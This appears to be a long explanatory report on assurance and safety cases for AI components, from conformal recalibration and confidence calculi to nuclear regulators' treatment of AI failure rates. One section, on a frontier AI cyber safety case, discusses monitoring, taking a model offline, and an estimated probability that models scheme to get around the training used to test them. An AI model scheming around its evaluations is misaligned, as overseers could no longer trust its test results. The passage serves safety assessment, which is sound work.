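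The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new setting. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes restoring coverage with 1,000 new images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 90.2% coverage on 1,000 images after recalibrating with another 1,000, against a target of 90%. Recalibration is harder when the important cases are rare. If 2% of weld films show a defect, 1,000 films from a new plant would include about 20 with defects, barely enough to calibrate the defects separately at 95%.

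### Indicators that test the assumptions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to link measurements made in service to the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. Lagging indicators count events such as accidents and system failures. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence answers, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

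In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) tested a way to update confidence in a safety claim during operation, using a traffic cone detector. The detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, or 95.7%. If new results were simply pooled with the old ones, ten misses in a row would lower the figure only to 95.3%. Their method therefore cuts confidence in the claim as soon as a threshold is crossed, and good results restore it gradually. They ran the trial in a simulator, which supplies the position of every cone. That information isn't available on a real road, so the dutyholder needs some indicators that don't depend on it.

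For the weld system, the dutyholder could attach an indicator to each doubt. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Doubt | Indicator | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of defects | Share of confirmed defects that are lack of fusion (20% in the test) | Above 40%: recalculate the detection rate |
| Wrong labels | Ultrasonic checks on welds that the labellers called sound | Any defect: relabel the films and rescore the test |
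| Missing requirements | Problems that staff report and no requirement covers | Any: review the requirements |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Share of films the workstation rejects | Double the usual share: read all films by hand until someone finds the cause |
| Measure unrelated to harm | Leaks at welds the system cleared | Any: stop relying on cleared results |
| Drift | Monthly scan of 60 reference welds with known defects | Three more misses than in the first month: retest in full |

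The monthly scan has to start with the physical welds, because a stored image can't show that the X-ray source has aged.

Tracking how many films the system flags reveals some changes much more easily than others. If 2% of films show a defect, the system should flag about 97 in every 1,000, though the count will usually vary by chance between 79 and 116. A jump to 140 would be obvious, but a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 75% would lower the count by only four, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Someone would have to check the cleared films to find the missed defects.

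### Why light sampling learns little

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 cleared films contain a defect, roughly what a 90% detection rate would produce. Then 10,000 cleared films would include 20 with defects. If a radiographer rereads 1% of the 10,000, or 100 films, they would find an average of 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 defects, even if they never miss one.

If the radiographer rereads 100 films, the chance of finding none of the 20 hidden defects is 82%. If there were three times as many hidden defects, it would still be 55%. If all 100 films are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of films with hidden defects is about 3%, so the result is compatible with nearly 300 such films. The radiographer would have to reread about 1,400 films to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

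The dutyholder can find more missed defects with the same effort by rereading films that the model almost flagged. If 15 of the 20 hidden defects are among the 500 cleared films with the highest scores, rereading 100 of those would turn up three on average. However, this would never reveal defects that the model scored very low, so part of the sample has to stay random.

### Triggers for a retest

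The dutyholder can list some triggers in advance, such as a new model version, a new scanner or a different grade of steel. When the model changes, Burton and Herd want evidence that improving one property hasn't made another unacceptably worse.

Other triggers come from software that compares incoming data with the test data. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points. Standard shift detectors raised alarms for all eight tasks, but the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to the size of the drop. Heavy reliance on a single input predicted the drop better, although one task with that weakness lost almost no coverage. Such an alarm is a good reason to run a small test on labelled cases, which can measure the loss.

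The calendar should also trigger a new test. In the study by Lawal and colleagues, the models for an air-quality sensor dataset were trained only on readings from before December. On held-out readings from that period, the methods they tracked covered 93% to 97% of readings. From December to March, one conformal method covered 86% to 93% each month, and another method only 69% to 74%. The earlier check could not reveal this drop because the change came with winter. If operators know that a plant's steam vents run harder in cold weather, they can schedule a test for the first cold week.

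### Relaxing controls as evidence grows

A component can start in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but its outputs control nothing. Keeping separate records for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do, can then show where it performs badly. Their road detector found 65% of people both overall and on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. An engineer could keep the detector out of use in those conditions while collecting more data. The results have to be sorted accurately, because even a few clear-day results filed under fog would make the detector look better in fog than it is.

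For the welds, the radiographer could begin by reading every film before seeing the system's answer, so that comparing the two shows what the system missed. If 2% of films show defects, it would take about 15,000 films to collect 300 with defects. If the results then supported the 90% target, the radiographer could read only the flagged films and a quarter of the cleared ones, and later a tenth of the cleared ones. Burton and Herd accept loosening restrictions in this way, but only after the dutyholder has repeated the assurance work. If field results contradict the safety case, they expect tighter restrictions or withdrawal from service.

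Each relaxation also reduces the evidence the dutyholder collects about misses. When the radiographer reads only a quarter of the cleared films, the dutyholder needs roughly four times as many cleared films to learn as much as before, and at a tenth it needs roughly ten times as many. Before each step, the dutyholder should write down which result would make it reverse the step and how many films it would take to see that result. It also has to keep enough radiographers in practice to go back to reading every film.

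## Can confidence in the whole argument be given as a number?

The manager who signs the weld system's safety case has a detection rate with a lower bound, a list of doubts and an indicator for each doubt. They might reasonably ask how confident the safety case's authors are in the whole argument. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) argues that the answer should be a number, because assessing a risk properly requires knowing how far to believe the claims behind it.

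### How a little doubt swamps a strong claim

Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the cart's bumper switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands, but can't say how it would behave if that claim were wrong. The cautious course is to assume that it would then fail every time:

P(failure on a demand) ≤ 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

This is about one failure in 91 demands, or 11 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. A stronger claim hardly helps, because if the engineer were 99% sure of one failure in 100,000, the result would still be 0.01001. With a claim of one in 10,000, the engineer would have to be 99.91% sure to bring the result down to one in 1,000.

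In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues start from the premise that people can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true, which they call "the inevitability of uncertainty". Much of this doubt comes from lack of knowledge, so they expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases.

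The engineer can improve the result by finding out how bad the switch could be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, write the calculation in a general form:

R = P × R(ok) + (1 − P) × R(not ok)

*P* is the probability that the argument is correct, and the two values of *R* are the risk if it is correct and the risk if it isn't. If the engineer could show that the switch works at least nine times in ten even when the claim is false, the overall failure probability would be at most 0.00199. For a trained detector, however, the worst case is sometimes realistic. For example, the cart's detector might never detect a worker in dark overalls.

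The 0.99 in the formula is a degree of belief about a particular switch, which a test alone does not provide. A switch that passes 4,603 tests without a failure supports a claim of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, but that percentage describes the test procedure. The two nearly coincide if the engineer considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test. The engineer would have to defend that assumption, and would then no longer need the formula, because the assumption and the test result already give a probability of about one in 4,605 that the next demand fails, roughly a fiftieth of the cautious figure.

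The tests may also have been nothing like real collisions. If the engineer sees a 5% chance of that, the belief drops from 99% to about 94%, and the cautious bound rises from 1% to 6%. The defence templates by Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this adjustment. Engineers start with a claim at a stated statistical confidence, list the reasons to doubt it, and arrive at a claim with a different confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues say the "calculus of confidence" for doing this is very much a research topic, and they expect engineers to judge the doubts without numbers in many situations.

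### Assurance 2.0

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed one such calculus as part of a method called Assurance 2.0. They treat confidence as a subjective probability, meaning an assessor's considered estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. They calculate it last, after two other checks.

The first check is whether the argument is logically valid, meaning that the conclusion of every step must be true if its supporting claims are. A step usually needs a "side claim" to meet this standard, which states the condition under which the step works. The cart's argument was that the detector sees a person at ten metres and the brakes stop the cart within four. Its side claim would be that nobody can step out less than four metres ahead. Once the side claim is written down, a reviewer can check it by walking the route and looking for doorways.

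Next, reviewers search for defeaters. The argument's authors have to refute each one, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. They also have to consider the combined risk of the residual doubts, since a hundred unresolved minor warnings from a code checker might be unacceptable even if ten might be acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict.

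The assessors assign probabilities only after that, starting with the evidence. They separate the measurement from what it is supposed to show. "The system flagged 285 of 300 films" is a measured claim that hardly anyone would dispute. "The system will find at least 90% of defects in this plant" is the useful claim, and the assessors estimate how probable it is given the measurement. They should also compare that probability with the one they held before the test. If they were already 90% sure and are now 91% sure, most of their confidence came from something other than the films.

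### How doubts add up

Until recently, Assurance 2.0 had two ways to combine the probabilities. If the sub-claims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidence in each. If they may be related, the assessor adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. The second method gives the lowest confidence consistent with the inputs.

With 20 sub-claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 82% for the whole argument, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 80%. With 100 sub-claims, the first method gives 37% and the second gives zero. A real safety case can easily contain 100 claims, and few authors could honestly be 99% sure of every one.

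In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Instead, the assessor decides how the sub-claims of each step relate to one another and picks a formula to match. They show the effect on three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may be related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
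| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of circumstances | Average of the three | 85% |
| All remove the same concerns | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes concerns independently of the others | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the second and third sub-claims if the earlier ones are true.)

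The result ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula, so the choice of formula can matter more than any of the inputs. An assessor can choose the wrong one without noticing. Averaging suits a claim about a single occasion that could arise in dry air, steam or darkness, such as "the cart will stop for the next person", but not the claim that three separate hazards are all under control. That claim can't be more probable than its least probable part, which here is 80%, but the average is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby mention hazards as an example of when to average, though in their version each part covers the circumstances in which a particular hazard occurs.

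Including a side claim can also make the calculated confidence from two methods lower than the confidence from one. In one example, assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% sure of the side claim that the methods are independent and sufficient, and multiplying by that figure reduces the result to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication gives no credit for the tests if the side claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude only that the second method adds little when the side claim is weak.

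Where sub-claims depend on each other in more complicated ways, they suggest a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows showing which quantities depend on which. Software updates all the probabilities when one changes. In their example, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the answer key used to mark the tests is unreliable. If the developers test only programs whose specification has passed a check for testability, that falls to 13%. They admit that they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", but the example still shows how such a network could be useful. The answer key for an AI component is its set of labels, so the weld team could use a network to explore whether relabelling the films would help more than collecting new ones.

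### A trial on a frontier AI model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can't give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. Evaluators can test this for known kinds of attack, but not for kinds that nobody has thought of. For those, the argument relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days.

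They assumed some probabilities for this part of the case to show how the method works:

| Sub-claim | Given the evidence | Side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five more days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the case failing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

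One more side claim, that the three steps follow each other without delay, was given a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all the confidences together gives about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, and these inputs cover only a small part of the full case.

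The 17% is not evidence about any real model, because its inputs were invented. The 99.3% is more informative because it doesn't depend on them. One input is a forecast of whether executives would follow an emergency protocol and switch off a profitable product within a day, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could make an outsider 99.3% sure of that. Bloomfield and Rushby later recalculated the example with their new formulas. They concluded that multiplying had been exactly right, because each step depends on the one before, and got 22% without the final side claim.

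Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain such probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Instead of experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of eight possible defeaters of the cyber argument. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the one for the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The estimate for the eighth, that models scheme to get around the training used to test them, was 19%.

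When the researchers ran the panel ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but the panel could still give the same wrong answer every time. Its fifty members are copies of one model trained on the same data, so they probably share many of the same mistakes even when they are assigned different job titles. Good results on general forecasting questions are also weak evidence of how well the panel judges defeaters, since nobody can check afterwards whether most defeaters were true.

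The sub-claims are not independent, because the same budget and staff might support all three steps. Adding a claim always lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case gets a lower score than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to correct for this, but two assessors may adjust it differently. The developer also has to assess the risk that monitoring misses a novel attack, without knowing what the attack would be.

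The numbers were more useful for comparing doubts. In the example, refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A team with time to investigate only one of them has a reason to choose detection, as long as reasonable changes to the inputs don't change the ranking. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but that the work of producing them can improve the safety case.

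### Separating ignorance from disbelief

An inspector who has seen a switch fail in half of its trials might give it a 50% chance of working next time. Another inspector, who has never seen the switch, might give the same figure. A single probability doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but two rival methods are designed to.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. After reading a test report, an assessor might put 0.6 on "the claim is true", 0.1 on "the claim is false" and 0.3 on "it could be either". Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, defined as 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. The inspector who has never seen the switch has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while both are 0.5 for the one who has watched the trials.

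Dempster's rule combines independent opinions. Suppose one reviewer puts 0.6 on a claim being true and leaves 0.4 on "either", meaning it could be true or false. Another puts 0.5 on true, 0.2 on false and 0.3 on either. Multiplying every pair of values and adding up the products for each outcome gives 0.68 for true, 0.08 for false and 0.12 for either. The remaining 0.12 comes from the contradictory pair, true from the first reviewer and false from the second. The rule discards it and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.77 for true, 0.09 for false and 0.14 for either.

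Discarding the contradictions causes trouble when reviewers disagree strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed this with a well-known example about medical diagnosis, which can be adapted to welds. One radiographer is 99% sure that a mark on a film is a gas pore and gives 1% to a crack. Another is 99% sure that it is trapped slag and also gives 1% to a crack. A crack is the only answer that both allow, so the rule makes a crack certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the lack of a settled one as a reason for caution. Their main criticism is that people use these methods to judge an argument's logic, its strength and the objections to it all at once.

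Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, has a similar starting point. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, plus a base rate, which is the probability assumed when there is no evidence. With *r* results for a claim and *s* against it, belief is usually *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2) and disbelief is *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2). The remainder is the uncertainty, the same quantity that *CUBICS* records for each driving condition.

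For the weld system's 285 detections and 15 misses, belief is about 0.94, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.01. To turn an opinion into an ordinary probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. The eight successes on rainy nights have a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so with a base rate of 0.5 the probability is 90%. The assessor can still see from the uncertainty of 0.2 how little evidence supports that figure.

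Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend this to a whole safety argument. A compositional semantics is a fixed set of rules for working out the meaning of a whole from its parts. Their scheme assigns an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and an operation to every link between them. For a link from a premise to a conclusion, the assessor must also give two opinions on the conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false.

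Without the uncertainty terms, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the weld assessor is 90% sure that the test films represent the plant. If they do, the assessor is 95% sure that the system finds at least nine defects in ten, and if they don't, only 20% sure. The overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. This calculation has the same form as the bumper-switch one, but uses a considered figure where that one assumed the worst case.

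How an assessor combines several items that support the same claim depends on whether the items overlap. Two reports of eight successes each, on different films, count as 16 successes, and the uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.11. If both reports describe the same eight films, the assessor averages them and the uncertainty stays at 0.2. An assessor could also easily discount for the same assumption twice, at different levels of the argument. To avoid this, Herd and colleagues either keep the assumption attached to every claim that depends on it or apply it once and mark it as used.

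These rules require assessors to state explicitly what a diagram of an argument usually leaves vague. To do so, assessors must make two extra judgements for every link, most of them without data. Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple example, so it is unclear how well it would work on a case with thousands of links.

A cruder approach is to count the objections, or defeaters. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool from fortiss, a German research institute, that derives belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters ruled out. In its example, 15 of 29 have been ruled out for the top claim. The count is easy to produce, but it doesn't show whether the other 14 are trivial or include one that would stop the project.

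### Testing the techniques

All of these methods can produce a number, but the number may not make sense. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway at NASA checked 12 published techniques for this problem. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed some of the inputs. They got implausible results from nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way because the papers describing them offered no suitable example.

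One technique calculated the confidence that a system is safe because its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list was complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

In the last row, an assessor who is almost certain that the list has gaps is still supposed to be 86% confident in the system.

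Another example had 21 hazards, with good evidence for all but one. A Dempster-Shafer technique scored the sufficiency of the whole argument at 0.765, compared with 0.801 when the evidence for every hazard was sound. The argument was accepted both times. Graydon and Holloway then treated 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.079. A third technique used a questionnaire about who had compiled the hazard list. The list could earn top marks even if two engineers known to be incompetent had compiled it, because one question asked only whether there was information about their competence.

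Graydon and Holloway accept that a few bad results don't show how often a technique fails, but the inventors had little evidence that their techniques usually work. Most offered a single example with a plausible answer. The best experiment involved 31 master's students, and the researchers apparently used the same answers to tune the technique and to check it. One team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. The experts had seen a presentation about the technique but no data on its accuracy.

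Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would never get as far as calculating these examples. An assessor who gave the hazard list a 0.1% chance of being complete would reject the argument at the logical stage. If the assessor did the calculation anyway, completeness would be a side claim, so they would multiply by the probability that the list is complete. Confidence in safety would then be 89.9% in the first row, 76.5% in the second and below 0.1% in the third, which is much more sensible. However, the main protection is a careful reader who notices the bad hazard list, and that reader would reject the argument without any calculation.

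Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker reply to Graydon and Holloway's objection about dividing up hazards, which applies to any method that takes averages. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because smaller parts would each deserve less confidence. They give the example of dividing a test campaign into ten, where each part does contain less evidence. But "no fire starts in the engine bay" is at least as likely to be true as "no fire starts anywhere", so each part of a divided hazard claim deserves at least as much confidence as the whole. The assessor can fix the problem by giving the ten parts together the same weight as the original claim, but has to remember to do so.

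Graydon and Holloway suggested three experiments that would be more informative than further examples. These would test whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The last experiment is the most important and the hardest, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report answers the criticisms with worked examples and reasoning, but contains no such experiments.

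### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases and similar arguments. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear view and one was positive. Some doubted that the information in an argument can be reduced to a single number, and some didn't trust the results. The one person with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. Most interviewees relied on review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and checklists.

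Nineteen people are a small sample, and their preference doesn't show that review works better. The Nimrod safety case also went through a review. Nobody has measured how often reviewers are right when they say they are confident, so the three experiments would be just as useful for testing them.

Both words and numbers have misled people making decisions about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns. If the managers had asked the engineers for a figure, it might have been a poor one, but they would at least have had to ask how the engineers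 arrived at it.

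## What do nuclear regulators do with a number claimed for an AI component?

Long before anyone offered them a trained model, nuclear regulators limited the reliability that a dutyholder may claim for a single software-based system. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Testing can support only limited claims, because a claim ten times stronger requires ten times as many failure-free tests.

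Installing more copies of a program doesn't remove the limit, because one fault can disable every copy at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to NEI (2021), the American nuclear industry's trade body, the US regulator offers plant operators three ways to rule it out. One is diversity, which means using designs that are unlikely to share a fault. A dutyholder who needs more reliability than the regulator will accept from one program therefore usually adds a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as a mechanical valve.

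This practice is well established. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an early issue of the British guide for inspectors, already had an appendix on software reliability claims. Eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries have a common position on safety critical software. They first published it in 2000 and revised it again in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026).

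### The two legs of a British software case

In Britain, the dutyholder also has to support its software in two separate ways, described in Parkes's slides for ONR, *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (2022). The first is production excellence, a demonstration that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system. Guerra lists its three parts: design practice that follows current standards, a modern quality management system, and a test programme that checks every function. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which people who didn't produce the system assess it thoroughly, using different methods from the producers.

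Neither leg produces a failure probability. The dutyholder proposes the figure its risk calculation needs, and the inspector judges whether the two legs are strong enough to support it. The American regulator, the NRC, reasons similarly. In a research letter on digital systems, it wrote that neither testing nor an audit of the development process can give adequate assurance on its own, and it recommended combining different types of evidence so that each covers gaps in the others.

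A trained model makes both legs harder to satisfy, as Adelard explains. Standards for conventional software are meant to prevent faults at each stage of development and to catch any remaining ones at the next stage. This works only if someone can trace how a design decision affects the program's behaviour, which nobody can do with trained weights. A developer could therefore comply with every clause of a standard and still know little about how the model will behave. A standard written for AI may also be out of date soon after publication.

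The independent leg has a similar gap. An outside team can analyse the code that runs the model and prove that certain errors, such as dividing by zero, will never occur, but it can do little to check the weights except test the model. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) therefore proposes considering more detailed arguments about particular properties of the system in place of the two legs.

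### The 2023 sandbox and the advice to assume failure

In 2023, regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI and published the results in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. In one, AI would help inspectors find defects in plant structures. In the other, it would help control robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed container in which technicians now handle highly radioactive material by hand.

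The glovebox group concluded that no one could yet put a numerical claim on the AI component. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had also failed. These levels, from the standard IEC 61508, grade safety functions by how rarely they fail. The lowest level covers functions that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands.

The report therefore advises that, until someone develops ways to assess the uncertainty, the dutyholder should assume that the AI fails wherever a failure could have significant consequences. This means entering a failure probability of 1 in the analysis and showing that the system as a whole still meets its requirements. For the glovebox, the main engineering change the group identified was to use a container that can withstand any force the faulty arms could exert. The dutyholder could then show that the material stays inside without knowing how often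 the arms fail.

The participants thought that many hours of industrial operation might support a lower reliability claim for a robot. A separate workshop covered AI that produces figures about the plant, such as how quickly a component is degrading. There, participants were willing to let machine learning inform automated processes for components of low safety significance. For components of the highest significance, ONR considered it difficult to make machine learning the primary argument in a safety case, though it might show how much margin the existing design has.

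ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental impact of nuclear sites in England, stressed that these were findings from two applications and not formal regulatory positions. No inspector has to insist on a failure probability of 1, and a dutyholder can argue for a lower one.

### What regulators and researchers have added since

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that no method currently exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability within a system. Without one, they said, it is hard to trust the component with a function "with any level of integrity". Reliability may have to come from how the parts around the component are arranged.

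In the same paper, the regulators nevertheless ask developers to choose quantifiable measures of the model's performance and accuracy and report them to the people who depend on the model. They also want someone to track error rates in service, and they consider a clear understanding of the uncertainty necessary. Where doubt remains, they suggest asking whether the plant could tolerate a failure or whether an independent and sufficiently reliable system could deal with it.

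According to its disclaimer, the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance for any of the three countries. If one regulator accepts a particular use of AI, the other two may still want to assess it themselves.

In April 2026, ONR published two research reports by Adelard and the results of a second sandbox. Adelard judged that AI components can't match conventional software for reliability, but it did not rule them out. It set out three arguments a dutyholder could make: that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it adds.

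The second sandbox covered two narrow uses, reading weld radiographs and characterising waste. ONR found no fundamental reason that the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, although their safety will depend on the detailed design. According to ONR, researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure the AI where a failure would have significant consequences. But ONR now sees indications that suitable safety and architectural design could make some systems demonstrably safe enough. This is more encouraging than its message in 2023, but it concerns the design of the whole system and gives no new support for a reliability figure for the component.

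These documents also have limited standing. The Adelard reports are a contractor's research, and ONR said the sandbox report does not represent a formal regulatory position. If a dutyholder applied to use one of these systems, an independent regulatory team would assess it.

International bodies are still at an early stage with AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published an introduction to deploying AI in nuclear power, and in April 2026 it was preparing a further document on safety and security. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised a first international sandbox on AI. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components, in low-integrity applications, in a phase lasting one to five years. It places critical uses, such as control rooms, in a phase of three to ten years. In March 2026 it judged that Britain's nuclear industry was still early in the phase that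 comes before these two.

### Why regulators want a figure they won't credit

Regulators can ask for an AI component's performance figures and still leave them out of the risk calculation, because most uses of a measured rate don't involve safety credit, which is the amount of risk reduction an assessor lets the case attribute to a component. For example, an AI system might pick intermediate-level waste out of mixed waste before a scanner checks what is left. If the designers use its measured miss rate only to choose the size of the scanner, and the rate turns out to be twice as high, the scanner will be busier than expected. But if the safety case relies on that figure, the plant may send more radioactive items to the wrong place than anyone has allowed for.

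The dutyholder also needs the measured rate to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard points out that a system can be safe for every possible output of its AI component, and that it would be just as safe with a random number generator in the component's place. Even then, the dutyholder has to show that the AI does its job better than a conventional alternative, which requires measuring both.

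The rate also matters when a failure of the AI means other safeguards are needed more often. The three regulators describe an AI system that decides which maintenance on a turbine to skip. Its mistakes don't release radiation, but they could make the turbine trip more often, and some of those trips would shut down the reactor and call on its protection systems. Suppose those systems fail once in 10,000 demands. If the AI raises the number of demands from one a year to two, it doubles the yearly probability of a protection failure, even though it has no safety function.

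### Sorting waste with and without credit for the AI

The waste sorter from ONR's second sandbox, which has a detection rate of about 80%, can show how much a safety case gains by taking credit for an AI component. The other figures here are invented, and so is the detail that a scanner checks everything the AI leaves behind as well as what it picks out.

Suppose 200 items of intermediate-level waste arrive each year. The AI misses 20% of such items and the scanner misses one in 1,000. An item reaches the low-level route only if both miss it:

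Items misrouted per year = 200 × P(scanner misses) × P(AI misses, given that the scanner misses)

The last factor is 0.2 only if the two kinds of miss are independent, and they may not be. For example, a thick steel pipe hides a radioactive item inside it from the camera and also weakens the radiation that reaches the scanner.

| Treatment of the AI | Calculation | Misrouted items |
|---|---|---|
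| Credited, misses independent | 200 × 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.04 a year (one in 25 years) |
| Credited, half the scanner's misses are hidden items that the AI always misses | 200 × 0.001 × 0.6 | 0.12 a year (one in about 8 years) |
| Credited, all the scanner's misses are such items | 200 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.2 a year (one in 5 years) |
| Not credited: the AI always misses | 200 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.2 a year (one in 5 years) |

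Each component's miss rate is the same in the first three rows, so testing the components separately would not show which row applies. If their misses are independent, adding the AI cuts the system's miss rate to one-fifth of the scanner's alone. If every scanner miss has a cause that also defeats the AI, adding the AI does not reduce the miss rate at all.

The last two rows have the same result, which is a major reason to assume that the AI fails. If the calculation already sets the AI's failure probability to 1, an overlooked shared cause cannot make the true result worse. But the scanner's figure must still be right for all 200 items. If the AI has already removed the easy ones, the scanner receives a harder mix. In the third row, the scanner's miss rate is one in 200 for the 40 items that reach it. A team that measured a rate of one in 1,000 on ordinary waste and applied it to those 40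 items would understate the risk by a factor of five.

Suppose the site allows at most one misrouted item in 20 years. The system meets that limit in the first row and fails it in the other three. The dutyholder could try to prove that the misses are independent, but it would need enough items that the scanner misses, and there is only one every five years. It would probably be easier to improve the scanner until it misses no more than one item in 4,000, which would meet the limit even without the AI. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 12,000 tests without a miss. A machine running one test every ten seconds could finish in about 33 hours, though some of the test sources would have to be inside steel pipes.

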